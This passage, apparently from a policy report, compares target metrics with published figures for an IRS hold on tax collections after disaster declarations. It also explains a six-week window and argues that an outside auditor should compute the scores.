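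| Time until everyone affected gets a letter with the right date | One week | The follow-up letter gave no date |
| Money taken by deduction or seizure during the hold | $0 | Not published |
| Outside collectors that confirmed the hold | All | Not published |
| Accounts put on hold by mistake | Published, with the cause | Not published |
| Requests for help still waiting when the hold ends | 0 | Not published |
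| Demands with an old due date after the restart | 0 | Not published |
| AI agent's wrongful refusals and wrongful grants | At most 1% and 5% | Not applicable |

The six weeks run from the end of April 2023 to 11 June. By the end of April, the government had made the last of that season's declarations, and 11 June is the latest date on the demands that the IRS followed up with a second letter. The true figure is probably higher because most of the declarations came earlier.

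An outside auditor should calculate the scores from the mailing and payment records. Otherwise, an agency could report that it had found no wrongful demands when it had never looked for any.
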